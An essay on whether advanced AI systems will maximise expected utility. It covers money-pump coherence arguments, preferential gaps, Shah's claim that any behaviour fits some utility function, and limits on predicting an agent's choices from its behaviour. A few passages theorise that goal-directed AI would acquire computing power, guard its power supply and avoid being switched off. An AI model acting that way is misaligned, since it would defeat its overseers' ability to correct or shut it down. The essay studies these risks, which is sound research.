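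According to the entry, an agent with limited computing power may never have fully coherent vNM preferences, but the word "utility" still applies if the agent combines degrees of belief with degrees of preference to reach its decisions. By this definition, the first drone and the chess program have utilities, but the drone with the wind rule does not, even though the same function fits its flights. The definition does not require an outcome with high utility to be good. For a machine whose goal is paperclips, an outcome with more paperclips has higher utility. The entry also does not assume that people have utilities over complicated outcomes, because their choices are too inconsistent.

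Parkes and Wellman (2015), in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the aim of AI research as building a "synthetic *homo economicus*", a machine version of the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They call this new species of machine *machina economicus*. Naudé expects AI systems to come closer to this ideal than people do, because machines face fewer limits on computing and can unlearn their biases. Correcting errors would bring a machine's choices closer to those of a maximiser, but it would not remove the computation that long plans require. A machine could also correct its errors by learning better rules, without calculating an expected utility.

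Naudé also argues that expected utility theory confines AI to narrow applications, which he identifies with Savage's small worlds. In 2023, he counted chatbots and search engines among them. He concluded that worries about whether AI shares human values might be less urgent, and that the risks of such systems were better described as safety issues.

AI systems have since moved well beyond those applications. Levine notes that they now browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. By May 2026, the best could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person around sixteen hours. It is hard to call the web a small world, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might find there.

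Naudé's conclusion depends on the premise that AI systems decide by expected utility. He supports it by treating the loss and reward functions used in training as equivalent to utility functions. But the training algorithm optimises these functions, and the trained system may decide in some other way. If it does, the difficulty of calculating expected utility in a large world does not stop the system from acting in one.

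## Does avoiding exploitation force an agent to maximise utility?

An AI system might come to maximise expected utility even if nobody designed it to, because any other way of choosing would sometimes waste things it wants. Writers on AI risk call arguments for this conclusion "coherence arguments". Most of them rely on money pumps, series of trades that each look good to an agent but together leave it worse off by its own preferences.

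### The argument in steps

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro seems to have introduced the argument to writing on AI. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he claimed that self-improving systems will converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he predicted that such systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In a talk on the subject, transcribed in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he gave the example of a chess program that should also play checkers. Before each action, the program must decide which game to play, so it needs a way to weigh one against the other, which a utility function provides.

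Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) makes the case through worked examples. In both writers, the argument runs roughly as follows, where an avoidable loss means ending up with something worse, by the agent's own ranking, than it could have had:

1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent will accept avoidable losses in some situations.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI system will not accept avoidable losses.
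3. So some utility function will fit the choices of a sufficiently advanced AI system.

Omohundro also expects the system to store its goals as a utility function, which is a claim about its internal workings and needs a further premise.

One of Yudkowsky's examples concerns Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who cares only about how many lives he saves. He can buy a liver transplant that saves one child for $1,000,000, or a dialysis machine that saves three people for $100,000. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more lives with the same money. If he can't save any more lives by moving money around, then some price per life fits his decisions, such as $500,000. He takes the options that save lives for less than that and rejects those that cost more. (A very large option can break this pattern if he can't afford it.)

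The same reasoning applies to someone who wants several things. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all her apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She now has 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost 3 apples for nothing. No exchange rate between apples and oranges would justify all three trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and then traded two oranges back for only 2 and 3 apples.

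### Pumping an agent with circular preferences

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap to something it prefers. It starts with A and pays $1 to swap A for C, $1 to swap C for B, and $1 to swap B for A. It now has A again and is $3 poorer. No utility function u fits its preferences, because u(A) would have to be higher than u(B), u(B) higher than u(C), and u(C) higher than u(A).

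This example supports only the part of the transitivity axiom that rules out loops of strict preference. It gives no support for the part about indifference, or for the completeness, continuity and independence axioms.

The pump also fails if the agent knows which offers are coming. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* analyses such cases by working backwards from the last offer. If the agent reaches the third offer, it will pay to swap B for A. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave it with A and $3 poorer, so it would refuse that offer and keep C. It therefore accepts the first offer, paying $1 for C, which it prefers to A, and then stops.

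The textbook repairs the argument with a different series of offers. The agent again starts with A:

1. It can pay $1 to keep A, and then the offers end.
2. If it refuses, it can swap A for B at no cost, and then the offers end.
3. If it refuses again, it can swap A for C at no cost.

At the third offer, the agent would take C, which it prefers to A. At the second, it would take B, because refusing leads to C. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B, and the agent would rather have A even after paying $1, so it pays. It could have kept both A and the dollar by refusing every offer. Foresight does not help here, because the agent pays to stop itself from making swaps it expects to make later.

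Yudkowsky gives a similar example for the independence axiom, based on Allais's problem. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a woman has these preferences. A coin toss will decide whether she gets to play, and a switch determines whether she would then receive the certain million or the 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts on the certain million. Before the toss, this gives her a 50% chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to move the switch and have a 45% chance of $5 million instead. If the coin lets her play, she faces a 90% chance of $5 million and would rather have the certain million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She is then two pennies poorer than if she had never touched it.

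If the agent foresees that she will move the switch back, she won't pay the first penny. But suppose moving the switch is free and a lock costs a penny. She might then move the switch to the $5 million gamble and pay to lock it there, although she could have the same gamble for nothing by not touching the switch again. Both repaired examples depend on the agent being unable to stick to a plan. An agent that could stick to one would not need to pay for a lock.

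### What the cited theorems assume

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that there are no coherence theorems, meaning theorems which state that an agent will accept avoidable losses unless some utility function fits its choices. Writers on AI risk had cited several theorems for that claim, and he went through what each one shows.

| Result | What it shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
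| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | A utility function fits preferences over lotteries if and only if they satisfy the four axioms. | It says nothing about losses. |
| Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem | These are similar results from other sets of axioms. | They also say nothing about losses. |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss. | They restrict beliefs but not preferences. |
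| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities. | It deals with neither preferences nor losses. |
| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy beats maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities. | It assumes complete and transitive preferences. |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In an example from Yudkowsky, someone gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. If he weights payoffs by these probabilities, he will give up an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails, because he values the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. Whichever way the coin lands, he loses a fifth of an apple. This is a good reason for his probabilities to add up to 1, but it has no bearing on whether he can rank apples against everything else he might want.

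The complete class theorem, due to Abraham Wald, comes closest to the result required for the argument, and Yudkowsky believes it is the real argument behind his examples. Suppose a farmer can plant wheat, which has a utility of 10 for her in a wet year and 0 in a dry one, or millet, which has the reverse. She can also plant beans, which have a utility of 4 in either. Neither wheat nor millet beats beans in both kinds of year. But if she tosses a coin to choose between wheat and millet, her expected utility is 5 whatever the weather, which is more than the 4 she would get from beans. She should therefore not plant beans, and no probability of rain would make them the best choice.

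The theorem generalises this result. If no other policy beats hers, she acts as if she had a probability of rain and maximised expected utility. But the example started with her utilities for each harvest and averaged them over the coin toss. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use probabilities, but only to someone whose preferences already have utilities.

Thornley also found mistakes in Omohundro's attempt to derive the vNM theorem from the absence of exploitable weaknesses. Omohundro left out continuity. He also left out completeness, and so treated the absence of loops in an agent's preferences as if it were full transitivity. Yudkowsky was more cautious about his own examples. He called them intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and accepted in the same footnote that mathematicians would not regard any of them as a proof.

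### Preferences with gaps

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that an agent can violate this even though it has to do something when faced with two options, because it can pick one without preferring it or being indifferent. His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who was indifferent would prefer the egg if it came with an extra dollar. Many people would still have no preference, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

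No utility function can represent a gap. The agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but has no preference between the album and either of them. If we treated the gaps as indifference, both egg options would have the same utility as the album, and therefore as each other. But the egg with a dollar must have a higher utility, because the agent prefers it.

The philosopher Ruth Chang described a money pump for such an agent in 1997. The agent starts with A+ and has no preference between A+ and B, so it may swap A+ for B. It also has no preference between B and A, so it may then swap B for A. If it makes both swaps, it loses a dollar it could have kept.

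Unlike the circular agent, this agent could avoid the loss by refusing either swap, without giving up anything it prefers. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, it will then refuse A, because A is worse than the A+ it gave up. It keeps B, which it does not rank below A+. Its preferences still have gaps, so no utility function fits them.

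Thornley proves that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the coming offers, and it can reason backwards from the last one. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y, which is worse than X. This would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

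### Replies to Thornley

One commenter, who had criticised coherence arguments himself, objected that coherence theorems do exist and gave a simple one. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent will pay to move from any possible world to any other. If no series of moves returns the agent to its starting world at a net cost, its preferences contain no loops. Thornley accepted that this is a theorem. But it rules out only loops, and it assumes completeness, because the function gives a price for every pair of worlds.

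The commenter agreed that there are no coherence theorems in Thornley's sense, but he thought that sense was odd, since a plain-English summary need not list every condition of a theorem. He also pointed out that others had already made much the same criticism by observing that no coherence argument shows an agent must have preferences at all. By the end, the two mostly disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. Whichever of them is right, the completeness condition matters for predicting how AI systems will behave, because an AI system's preferences might be incomplete.

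In his 2022 book on money pumps, Johan Gustafsson argues for each of the vNM axioms, including completeness. A defender of the money pump for completeness can say that a rational agent should consider only what it can still get. If the agent holds B and someone offers A, it should not matter whether the agent gave up A+ an hour ago. By this standard, Thornley's rule is irrational because it makes the agent treat the same offer differently depending on the past.

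Thornley answers that Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is a prediction. An AI system that remembers what it turned down can follow the rule and avoid the loss, even if following it is irrational. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* claims that nearly all preferences that violate the vNM axioms can support an avoidable loss. For preferences with gaps, "support" can only mean that they permit the loss, which is not enough to predict that AI systems will close their gaps. The problem also affects the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume that the agent's preferences are complete.

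The rule is less convincing when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the agent swaps A+ for B, a fire destroys B, and someone then offers it A or nothing. Taken literally, the rule makes the agent turn down A and end up with nothing. Thornley would say that any loss here comes from the agent's ignorance, not from a defect in its preferences. That defends his claim about preferences, but a real-world AI system almost never knows every offer it will get, so it would need a more flexible rule.

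A more serious challenge comes from thinking of an agent with gaps as a committee. Suppose it has two members, Ann and Ben, and accepts a swap only if neither objects. A coin toss will decide which of two swaps comes up:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Swap on heads | −1 | +3 |
| Swap on tails | +3 | −1 |

Whichever swap comes up, one member vetoes it, so the committee gets nothing. If it agreed before the toss to accept either swap, each member would expect to gain 1. The committee's own ranking favours that plan, but Thornley's rule does not require the committee to adopt it. A committee that chooses one plan for everything it might face will miss some gain of this kind unless the plan maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, in which case a utility function would fit the plan.

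This comes close to what the argument about AI needs, but it requires each member to already have a vNM utility function, and the committee to judge in advance how likely each offer is and then keep to its plan. Some gaps may not involve anything like a committee. A commenter on Thornley's essay mentioned AI systems that imitate people's incomplete preferences, and systems trained in a way that makes them stick to a default option in unfamiliar situations. Such systems may have no hidden members who would gain from a deal.

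Thornley accepts that ordinary training might produce advanced AI systems whose choices fit a utility function, for reasons unrelated to money pumps. He also thinks incomplete preferences might help make AI safer, and suspects that researchers overlooked this option because they believed coherence arguments had ruled out such preferences.

### Pressure towards coherence

A weaker claim survives these objections. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that avoidable losses give agents an incentive to become more consistent. An agent may want to reform itself, its makers may want to fix it, or more consistent rivals may outperform it. Any of these could make consistent agents more common without guaranteeing that every advanced agent becomes consistent.

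Rohin Shah objects that any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace replies that whether an agent faces this pressure depends on the preferences it actually has. In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes that made the upgrade worthwhile. If the program wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two, even though an observer could invent a different goal that these purchases serve, such as prolonging the conversation with the salesperson.

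Grace expects such reforms to be modest. Suppose an agent has no settled view of what a red ball is worth and accepts any price from 10 to 15 blue balls. It could buy a red ball for 15 and sell it for 10, losing 5 blue balls each time. She thinks the agent is more likely to settle on a value of, say, 12 than to develop a strange new desire that makes its old trades look sensible. It would then pursue much the same aims with less waste.

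However, the agent could instead stop the losses by refusing to sell a red ball for less than it paid, a rule similar to Thornley's. The agent would still have no settled value for red balls, so the pressure to avoid losses does not always favour completing one's preferences. Which solution an agent adopts may depend on which is easier to learn or to program.

The strength of the pressure is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists conditions under which an agent would reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the likely losses must be large enough to make reform a priority, and the prospect of loss must motivate the agent to change. The last condition may not hold. The circular agent that paid $3 to get back to A might conclude that the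 money was well spent, since it bought three swaps that were each an improvement.

People meet some of these conditions and are still inconsistent. Grace notes that humans persistently violate expected utility theory in Allais's problem, even after hundreds of thousands of years in which consistency might have been an advantage. She doesn't treat this as decisive for AI, because well-designed computers have done other things that took humans just as long to achieve through biological and cultural evolution. An AI system may also be far easier to modify than a person. But an agent that only had tendencies to act in certain ways would have no preferences to make consistent.

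### What selection rewards

Economists have a similar argument about firms. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that the firms that survive in a market are those that make a profit, whatever their managers intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where the remaining travellers will be, although none of them planned it. Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that fell far short of maximising profit would probably soon go out of business. He concluded that economists could treat firms as if they maximised profit, even if managers relied on habit or luck.

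Levine applies the same idea to AI. An agent with circular preferences pays for a series of trades that brings it back to what it started with, so it ends up poorer. Competition may therefore favour agents that a utility function describes well, even if nobody designed them to maximise anything.

For selection to work in either case, agents must differ in ways that affect their results, and those differences must last. A firm that profits by luck will not keep profiting unless it repeats what worked. Competition must also have time to remove the losers before conditions change. Even then, a firm only needs to do better than its rivals, so it may survive while falling far short of the best it could do. Alchian stressed that a firm needs some profit to survive, not the largest possible profit.

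Selection also acts on an agent's overall results, and consistency is only one part of those. Suppose a trading program with excellent forecasts would earn 10% a year but loses one percentage point to inconsistent trades. A perfectly consistent rival with worse forecasts earns 8%. After 20 years, the inconsistent program has multiplied its capital by 5.6 and the consistent one by 4.7. Competition would favour the inconsistent program until a rival matched its forecasts without its mistakes. Its losses might grow if other traders noticed the mistakes and offered it a series of trades that exploited them.

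Firms and AI systems also differ in what counts as a loss. Profit is an amount of money, and a firm that runs out of money has to close regardless of what its owners want. A money pump leaves an agent worse off by its own ranking, but that loss may not matter in the market. An agent that consistently wanted to give away all its money would satisfy every axiom and soon go bankrupt, while an agent with circular preferences about paintings might do very well if it never traded paintings.

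Developers and customers do most of the selecting among AI systems. They keep systems that do useful work at an acceptable price, and they may reject one whose goals are perfectly consistent but unwelcome. This favours consistency in the tasks they pay for and check. It favours consistency across every choice a system might face only if inconsistency elsewhere also harms its work, or if general consistency is an easy way to be consistent at particular tasks.

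### From consistent choices to calculation

Even if every premise about avoidable losses were true, it would follow only that some utility function fits the agent's choices. Yudkowsky's discussion of Robert shows this. If Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every one that costs more than $600,000, and has no options in between, a price of $510,000 fits his decisions as well as one of $590,000. He may have neither figure in mind. He could find it repugnant to put a price on a life and just rearrange the budget until he cannot save any more lives.

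An agent with circular preferences could escape its money pump by keeping a list that ranks A first, B second and C third, and accepting only swaps for something higher on the list. Utilities of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C would fit its choices, but the agent would not store those numbers or calculate with them.

Omohundro's prediction that systems will represent their goals as utility functions therefore needs an argument about engineering. One such argument is that a stored utility function is compact. With utilities for a hundred outcomes and a way to estimate probabilities, a system could rank any gamble over those outcomes, including gambles it had never encountered. A list of rules for ranking the same gambles might be enormous, so a system that rewrote its own code might prefer the utility function.

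But calculation also costs money, sometimes more than it saves. A system that would have to spend $10 on computing to avoid losing $1 to inconsistent trades would lose less by accepting the trades. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. He adds that if a machine is much more intelligent than we are, we may not be able to see its remaining mistakes, so it could make sense for us to think of it as if it had coherent preferences. Expected utility would then be an as-if model of the machine, which might actually make its decisions in some other way.

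## Why any behaviour can be described as utility maximisation

Coherence arguments aim to show that some utility function will fit the choices of an advanced AI system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that we would learn nothing about the system from this, because any behaviour fits some utility function. Grace notes that others had made the same observation before him.

### Shah's construction

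Any agent's policy maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history (a complete course of events, including the agent's own actions) in which the agent always does what the policy prescribes, and 0 to every other history. An agent that follows the policy is certain to get 1, which is the maximum. AI Impacts describes a version for an observer who knows only what the agent has done so far, in which the observer ranks that history above all others.

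Suppose a robot has no sensors, makes no plans and does nothing but twitch. The construction assigns a utility of 1 to histories in which the robot twitches at every step for as long as it works, so the robot is a perfect utility maximiser.

Shah's function gives the robot one point for each action that matches its policy, but the policy may not earn the most points. Suppose the robot always twitches and breaks after ten twitches, but resting for one step first would let it make fifteen. Twitching straight away earns 10 points and resting first earns 15, so the robot isn't maximising its points. Giving it no points after its first departure from the policy fixes this.

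A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would rest first. It might also guard its power supply, and Shah agrees that a superintelligent version would be dangerous. An observer who knows the robot has this goal can predict what it will do in situations she has never seen. She can't do that with the utility function for a robot that just twitches, because she has to know its behaviour before she can write the function. If it stops twitching on Tuesday, for example, she assigns a utility of 1 to histories in which it stops on Tuesday.

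An even simpler function gives every history the same utility. Every action then has the same expected utility, so whatever the agent does maximises it.

An agent caught in a money pump can also be described as maximising utility over histories, because it may value the trades themselves. AI Impacts compares this with buying plane tickets. A traveller who flies out and back ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted the trip.

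### How economists make the model testable

Economists face the same problem. If a shopper's utility could depend on the date, the prices and the colour of the till, some utility function would fit all her purchases. So economists assume that she cares only about bundles of goods, and usually also that more of any good is better.

Suppose a woman spends $10 a week on apples and pears. In the first week apples cost $1 and pears $2, and in the second week the prices are swapped.

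| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears | What she buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | $10 | $8 | 2 apples and 4 pears |
| Second week | $8 | $10 | 4 apples and 2 pears |

No utility function that rises with both goods fits these purchases:

1. In the first week, she could have bought 4 apples and 2 pears and spent the remaining $2 on two more apples. She chose 2 apples and 4 pears instead, so u(2, 4) is at least u(6, 2), which is higher than u(4, 2).
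2. In the second week, she could have bought 2 apples and 4 pears and spent the remaining $2 on two more pears. She chose 4 apples and 2 pears instead, so u(4, 2) is at least u(2, 6), which is higher than u(2, 4).
3. Each of the two baskets would therefore need a higher utility than the other.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about when a finite list of a shopper's purchases fits some utility function that rises with every good. In this theorem, basket A beats basket B if the shopper bought A when B cost no more, and beats it outright if B cost less. The purchases fit such a function if and only if there is no loop of baskets in which each beats the next and at least one does so outright. If any such function fits, so does a continuous one for which a mixture of two equally good baskets is never worse than either.

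The test can be too easy to pass. If prices never change and the woman has $10 one week and $20 the next, she will pass whatever she buys, as long as she spends it all. She could not have afforded the $20 basket in the first week, so no loop is possible. Anyone testing a person or a language model needs to offer budgets that could reveal a loop.

An economist can also keep the model when someone's choices seem to contradict it. The woman's tastes may have changed between the two weeks, or she may think more expensive fruit is better, which would explain why she bought more of whichever fruit cost more both times. Either explanation may be true, but each lets utility depend on something new. An economist who always allowed such changes would end up with Shah's construction.

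### Utility that depends only on outcomes

One restriction proposed for AI is to use outcome utility, which depends only on the resulting state of the world, instead of history utility, which can also depend on how the world got there.

A security robot might patrol by moving every hour from the front door to the back door, then to the garage, then to the front door again. After three moves it is back where it started with less charge in its battery. If its utility depends only on its position and charge, and increases with charge, then no utility function fits this behaviour, because the robot could have stayed at the front door and kept its charge. But the behaviour does fit a utility function that depends on the robot's history, such as one that counts the doors it has checked.

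The restriction therefore rules out some behaviour, but in this case it rules out a robot that does exactly what its owner wants. A defender of the restriction could say that the outcome that matters is whether a burglar gets in. This is probably right, but she is relying on her knowledge of what patrols are for. She couldn't tell from the robot's movements alone which features of the world its utility should depend on.

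A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* points out that human values also concern the whole history of the world, since we would prevent suffering in the past if we could. Another difficulty is that the world contains records of its past. If a camera films the robot's patrols, the final state of the world includes the film, so an outcome utility can reward a film of a complete patrol. With good enough records, outcome utility can fit anything that history utility can.

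Shah allows that AI systems may care about outcomes, but argues that the theorems give no reason to expect it. Yudkowsky replies that training does, because developers grade systems on later results. A system that runs in circles gets low grades, so training removes any preference for doing so. Another participant in the discussion thought this was a good argument, but said it was a separate premise about how developers train AI, which Yudkowsky had often left unstated.

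That participant imagined a pretend stock market for teenagers who care nothing for the money but love to see a price reach 666. An observer who assumed that the teenagers wanted money would see many avoidable losses in their trades. A critic replied that such players would soon run out of money, leaving the market to those who traded consistently. For AI, the question is whether anything penalises systems that care about something other than outcomes. Training on long tasks with a checkable result penalises them, at least for the results that developers check.

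### Simplicity

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, reviewed Shah's argument and accepted that expected utility maximisation rules out no behaviour unless further constraints are added. But Kosoy reads Yudkowsky as claiming that if an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Kosoy thinks researchers should look for assumptions that would make the model informative.

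One way to rule out some behaviour is to allow only simple utility functions. A list of 1,000 arbitrary choices between two actions takes 1,000 bits to write down, and so does a utility function built from the list. Limiting the function to 500 bits would therefore exclude almost every such list.

A researcher who had used the construction in a paper before Shah gave a physical reason for such a limit. If an agent can observe any of ten things at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 possible sequences of observations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store a separate arbitrary action for each one, so the behaviour of real systems must have some pattern, though the pattern need not be a goal. A motor that twitches at every step is easy to build, and its behaviour maximises a very short utility function, "1 if it always twitches, 0 otherwise", as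 well as an even shorter one that gives everything the same utility.

A limit on complexity may also exclude the wrong things, because human values are complicated and a strict limit would exclude people and any AI system that shared their values. The essay *What do people mean when they say that something will become more…* adds that simplicity seems irrelevant. If one collector wants coins with the highest total value and another wants coins with the largest total size, the simplicity of their goals doesn't affect which of them is closer to being a maximiser.

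### Fernandez's reply

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's argument but thought it missed the connection between utility and goals. In his view, a system pursues a goal if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser, where "best" can mean quickest. For example, a person could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but she could do it much faster by asking what she would play if she wanted to win.

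The best description of a behaviour can also be defined as the shortest program that predicts it. One program that predicts the twitching robot simply prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement with the highest utility under Shah's construction. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so by Fernandez's test the robot has no goal. Changing the programming language can change the difference in length by at most a fixed amount.

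This improves on limiting only the utility function, because it also takes the world model and the search into account. It rules out the twitching robot and bottle caps, but not chess programs. Fernandez justifies it by arguing that if the best way to predict a system is to imagine having its goal, we should expect it to do what we would do with that goal, such as gathering computing power and avoiding being switched off.

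Shah objected that which model is quickest depends on what the observer knows. Many of his relatives talk about their laptops as if the machines wanted things, and that may be the best model they have, but they have no reason to fear that their laptops will take over the world. One reply was that a model can attribute a goal to a system without attributing much ability to reach it, as with a mouse, which has goals but is harmless.

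The shortest-program version does not depend on the observer's knowledge in this way, but no general method can find the shortest program. A reader raised the related difficulty that we can't test whether a maximiser model predicts a new AI design well without working out how the design behaves. By then we could answer the question we cared about, such as whether the design would deceive us, without the model.

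An observer can also make a utility model fit by adding exceptions. Some Go programs play at a superhuman level but lose to opponents who build certain circular patterns of stones. The observer can predict most of these programs' moves by assuming they try to win, and can add an exception for circular patterns. The more exceptions she needs, the less useful it is to call the programs maximisers.

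### Functions that only a capable agent can maximise

If almost everything is already a perfect maximiser, it makes no sense to say that AI systems will become more like one. *What do people mean when they say that something will become more…* therefore proposes another restriction, which is to count only utility functions that an agent cannot maximise until it is very capable.

Stockfish, a modern chess program, is much stronger than Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Each program perfectly maximises its own utility function if that function is a table that gives 1 to whatever move the program makes in each position, but Stockfish comes closer to maximising a function that gives 1 for winning and 0 for losing. The restriction excludes the tables and the twitching function because a weak program or a cheap motor can maximise them.

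Requiring a utility function to be hard to maximise also excludes some functions that predict behaviour well. A thermostat keeps a room near 20°C, and a function that gives higher utility to temperatures closer to 20°C predicts well when it will switch on the heating, but a simple device can come close to maximising that function. The requirement can also make the argument circular. If an observer chooses a hard function after seeing what a capable system does, the claim that capable systems are better maximisers is true only because of how she chose the function. To avoid this, she must fix the function in advance, as people can with chess because they already know what counts as winning.

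The essay justifies the restriction by arguing that some kinds of agent will lose resources and fall behind their competitors. For example, someone who prefers a red apple in odd hours and a green one in even hours might pay a cent to swap every hour and lose 24 cents a day. The essay suggests that the survivors' preferences will stay the same over time and will not depend on tiny differences.

But a commenter replied that he takes the train to work every morning and home every evening, and nobody thinks the train company is exploiting him. He also rotates between cherries, plums and oranges, depending on what he ate last. His preferences look inconsistent only to someone who misunderstands what he has preferences over.

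Sensitivity to small differences is a fault in some tasks and useful in others. An agent whose utility depends on the exact shade of an apple will often fail to get the outcome it prefers, because its camera is not that accurate. In chess, however, moving one pawn by one square can change which move is best, so a good program should take such differences into account.

### Demski's case against functions of whole worlds

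Taken literally, a utility function over outcomes must assign a number to every possible state of the world. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) argues against a view it calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, utility is a function of worlds, and a program can calculate that function to any accuracy.

The requirement that a program can calculate utility excludes some preferences that look harmless. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it presses a button on any day and −10 if it never does. A program can read a record of the days until it finds the press, then output 10. If the agent never presses the button, the program keeps reading for ever and never outputs −10. The usual justification for the requirement is that an agent must be able to use its utility function in its calculations.

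Demski replies that an agent only needs to value events, such as "I spend the week by the sea", not whole worlds. He uses a theory that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed, in which an event's value is the average of the values of the more specific events it includes, weighted by their probabilities. If a sunny week by the sea has a value of 1, a rainy one has 0.4, and the chance of sun is 70%, the week's value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82.

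An agent of this kind will press the button. Suppose it starts with a 1/2 probability that it will never press, 1/4 that it will press on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Its chance of ever pressing is 1/2, so the value of its situation is 0. After one day without a press, the chance falls to 1/3 and the value to about −3.3. After two days, they fall to 1/5 and −6. Pressing now is worth 10, so the agent presses at once.

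A reviewer was not convinced that anyone needs preferences that no program can calculate, and doubted that Demski's theory handles them so easily. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random and presses a button when the program stops. An agent can calculate the chance of a press on any given day, but no method can calculate the exact chance that the program will ever stop. The reviewer agreed, though, that defining utility over physical configurations is a problem, because an agent would need a new utility function whenever its understanding of physics improved.

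Demski doubts that people have utility functions, even approximately, but finds it easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. His approach suggests a further restriction, that an agent can have preferences only about things it can think about. The twitching robot cannot think about anything, so it would have no preferences. To apply this test to an AI system, researchers would have to study how it represents the world as well as what it does.

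### Predicting an agent that is known to maximise

Shah's construction works because the observer can choose any utility function. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) remove that freedom. They assume that an AI system maximises expected utility, that observers can see the utility it receives, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it is observed. They then ask what the system will do in a different environment.

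In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here A and B, and its utility is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Observers have seen the results of both treatments:

| Patients' blood pressure | Share of patients | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Level 0 | 60% | 33% | 33% |

Overall, 40% of patients do well on A and 60% on B, so the AI chooses B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at level 1. Everyone observed at that level did well on B, but patients on the drug may respond differently, because something unobserved, such as fitness, may affect both a patient's blood pressure and how treatment works for them. Bellot and colleagues construct two sets of beliefs that fit all the observations equally well. With one set, the AI expects 20% of the new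 patients to do well on A and 80% on B, and chooses B. With the other, it expects 80% to do well on A and 40% on B, and chooses A.

Of 100 patients, 40 would have been at level 1 anyway. All 40 do well on B and 20 of them do well on A, which puts B ahead by 20. Nobody has seen how the other 60 respond at level 1, so the AI could believe that all 60 would do well on A and none on B, or the reverse. Its estimate of B's lead across all 100 could therefore be anything from −40 to +80. Without any observations, the range would be −100 to +100, so the observations narrow it but don't determine the choice.

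Observers can sometimes be sure what the AI will choose in a new situation. Suppose 90 of every 100 patients were already at level 1, and 80 of the 100 did well on B and 20 on A. B's lead would be at least 60 − 10 = 50, so observers could be sure that the AI would choose B. Prediction generally works best when the new situation was already common in the old one. Watching the AI in several environments can also narrow the range of possibilities.

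If observers know only that the causes of blood pressure will change, but not how, no amount of earlier behaviour rules out either treatment. They also cannot tell from the AI's behaviour whether it regards its decisions as fair, in the sense that a patient from another group would have done just as well. Any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing that its decisions are perfectly fair.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the old environment may be slightly wrong, the range of −40 to +80 widens to about −55 to +88. If the AI ignores differences in expected utility below some small margin, observers can rule out a treatment only when the other is better by more than that margin.

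The AI may also have learned to pursue something slightly different from the utility that observers see. Suppose it has its own measure of whether a patient does well, and at least 90% of the patients who do well by the doctors' measure also do well by the AI's. B's lead could then be anywhere from −64 to +82. If observers know nothing about how the two measures are related, the range goes back to −100 to +100, and the AI's past choices don't help them predict its next one.

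## Tests of whether language models have utilities

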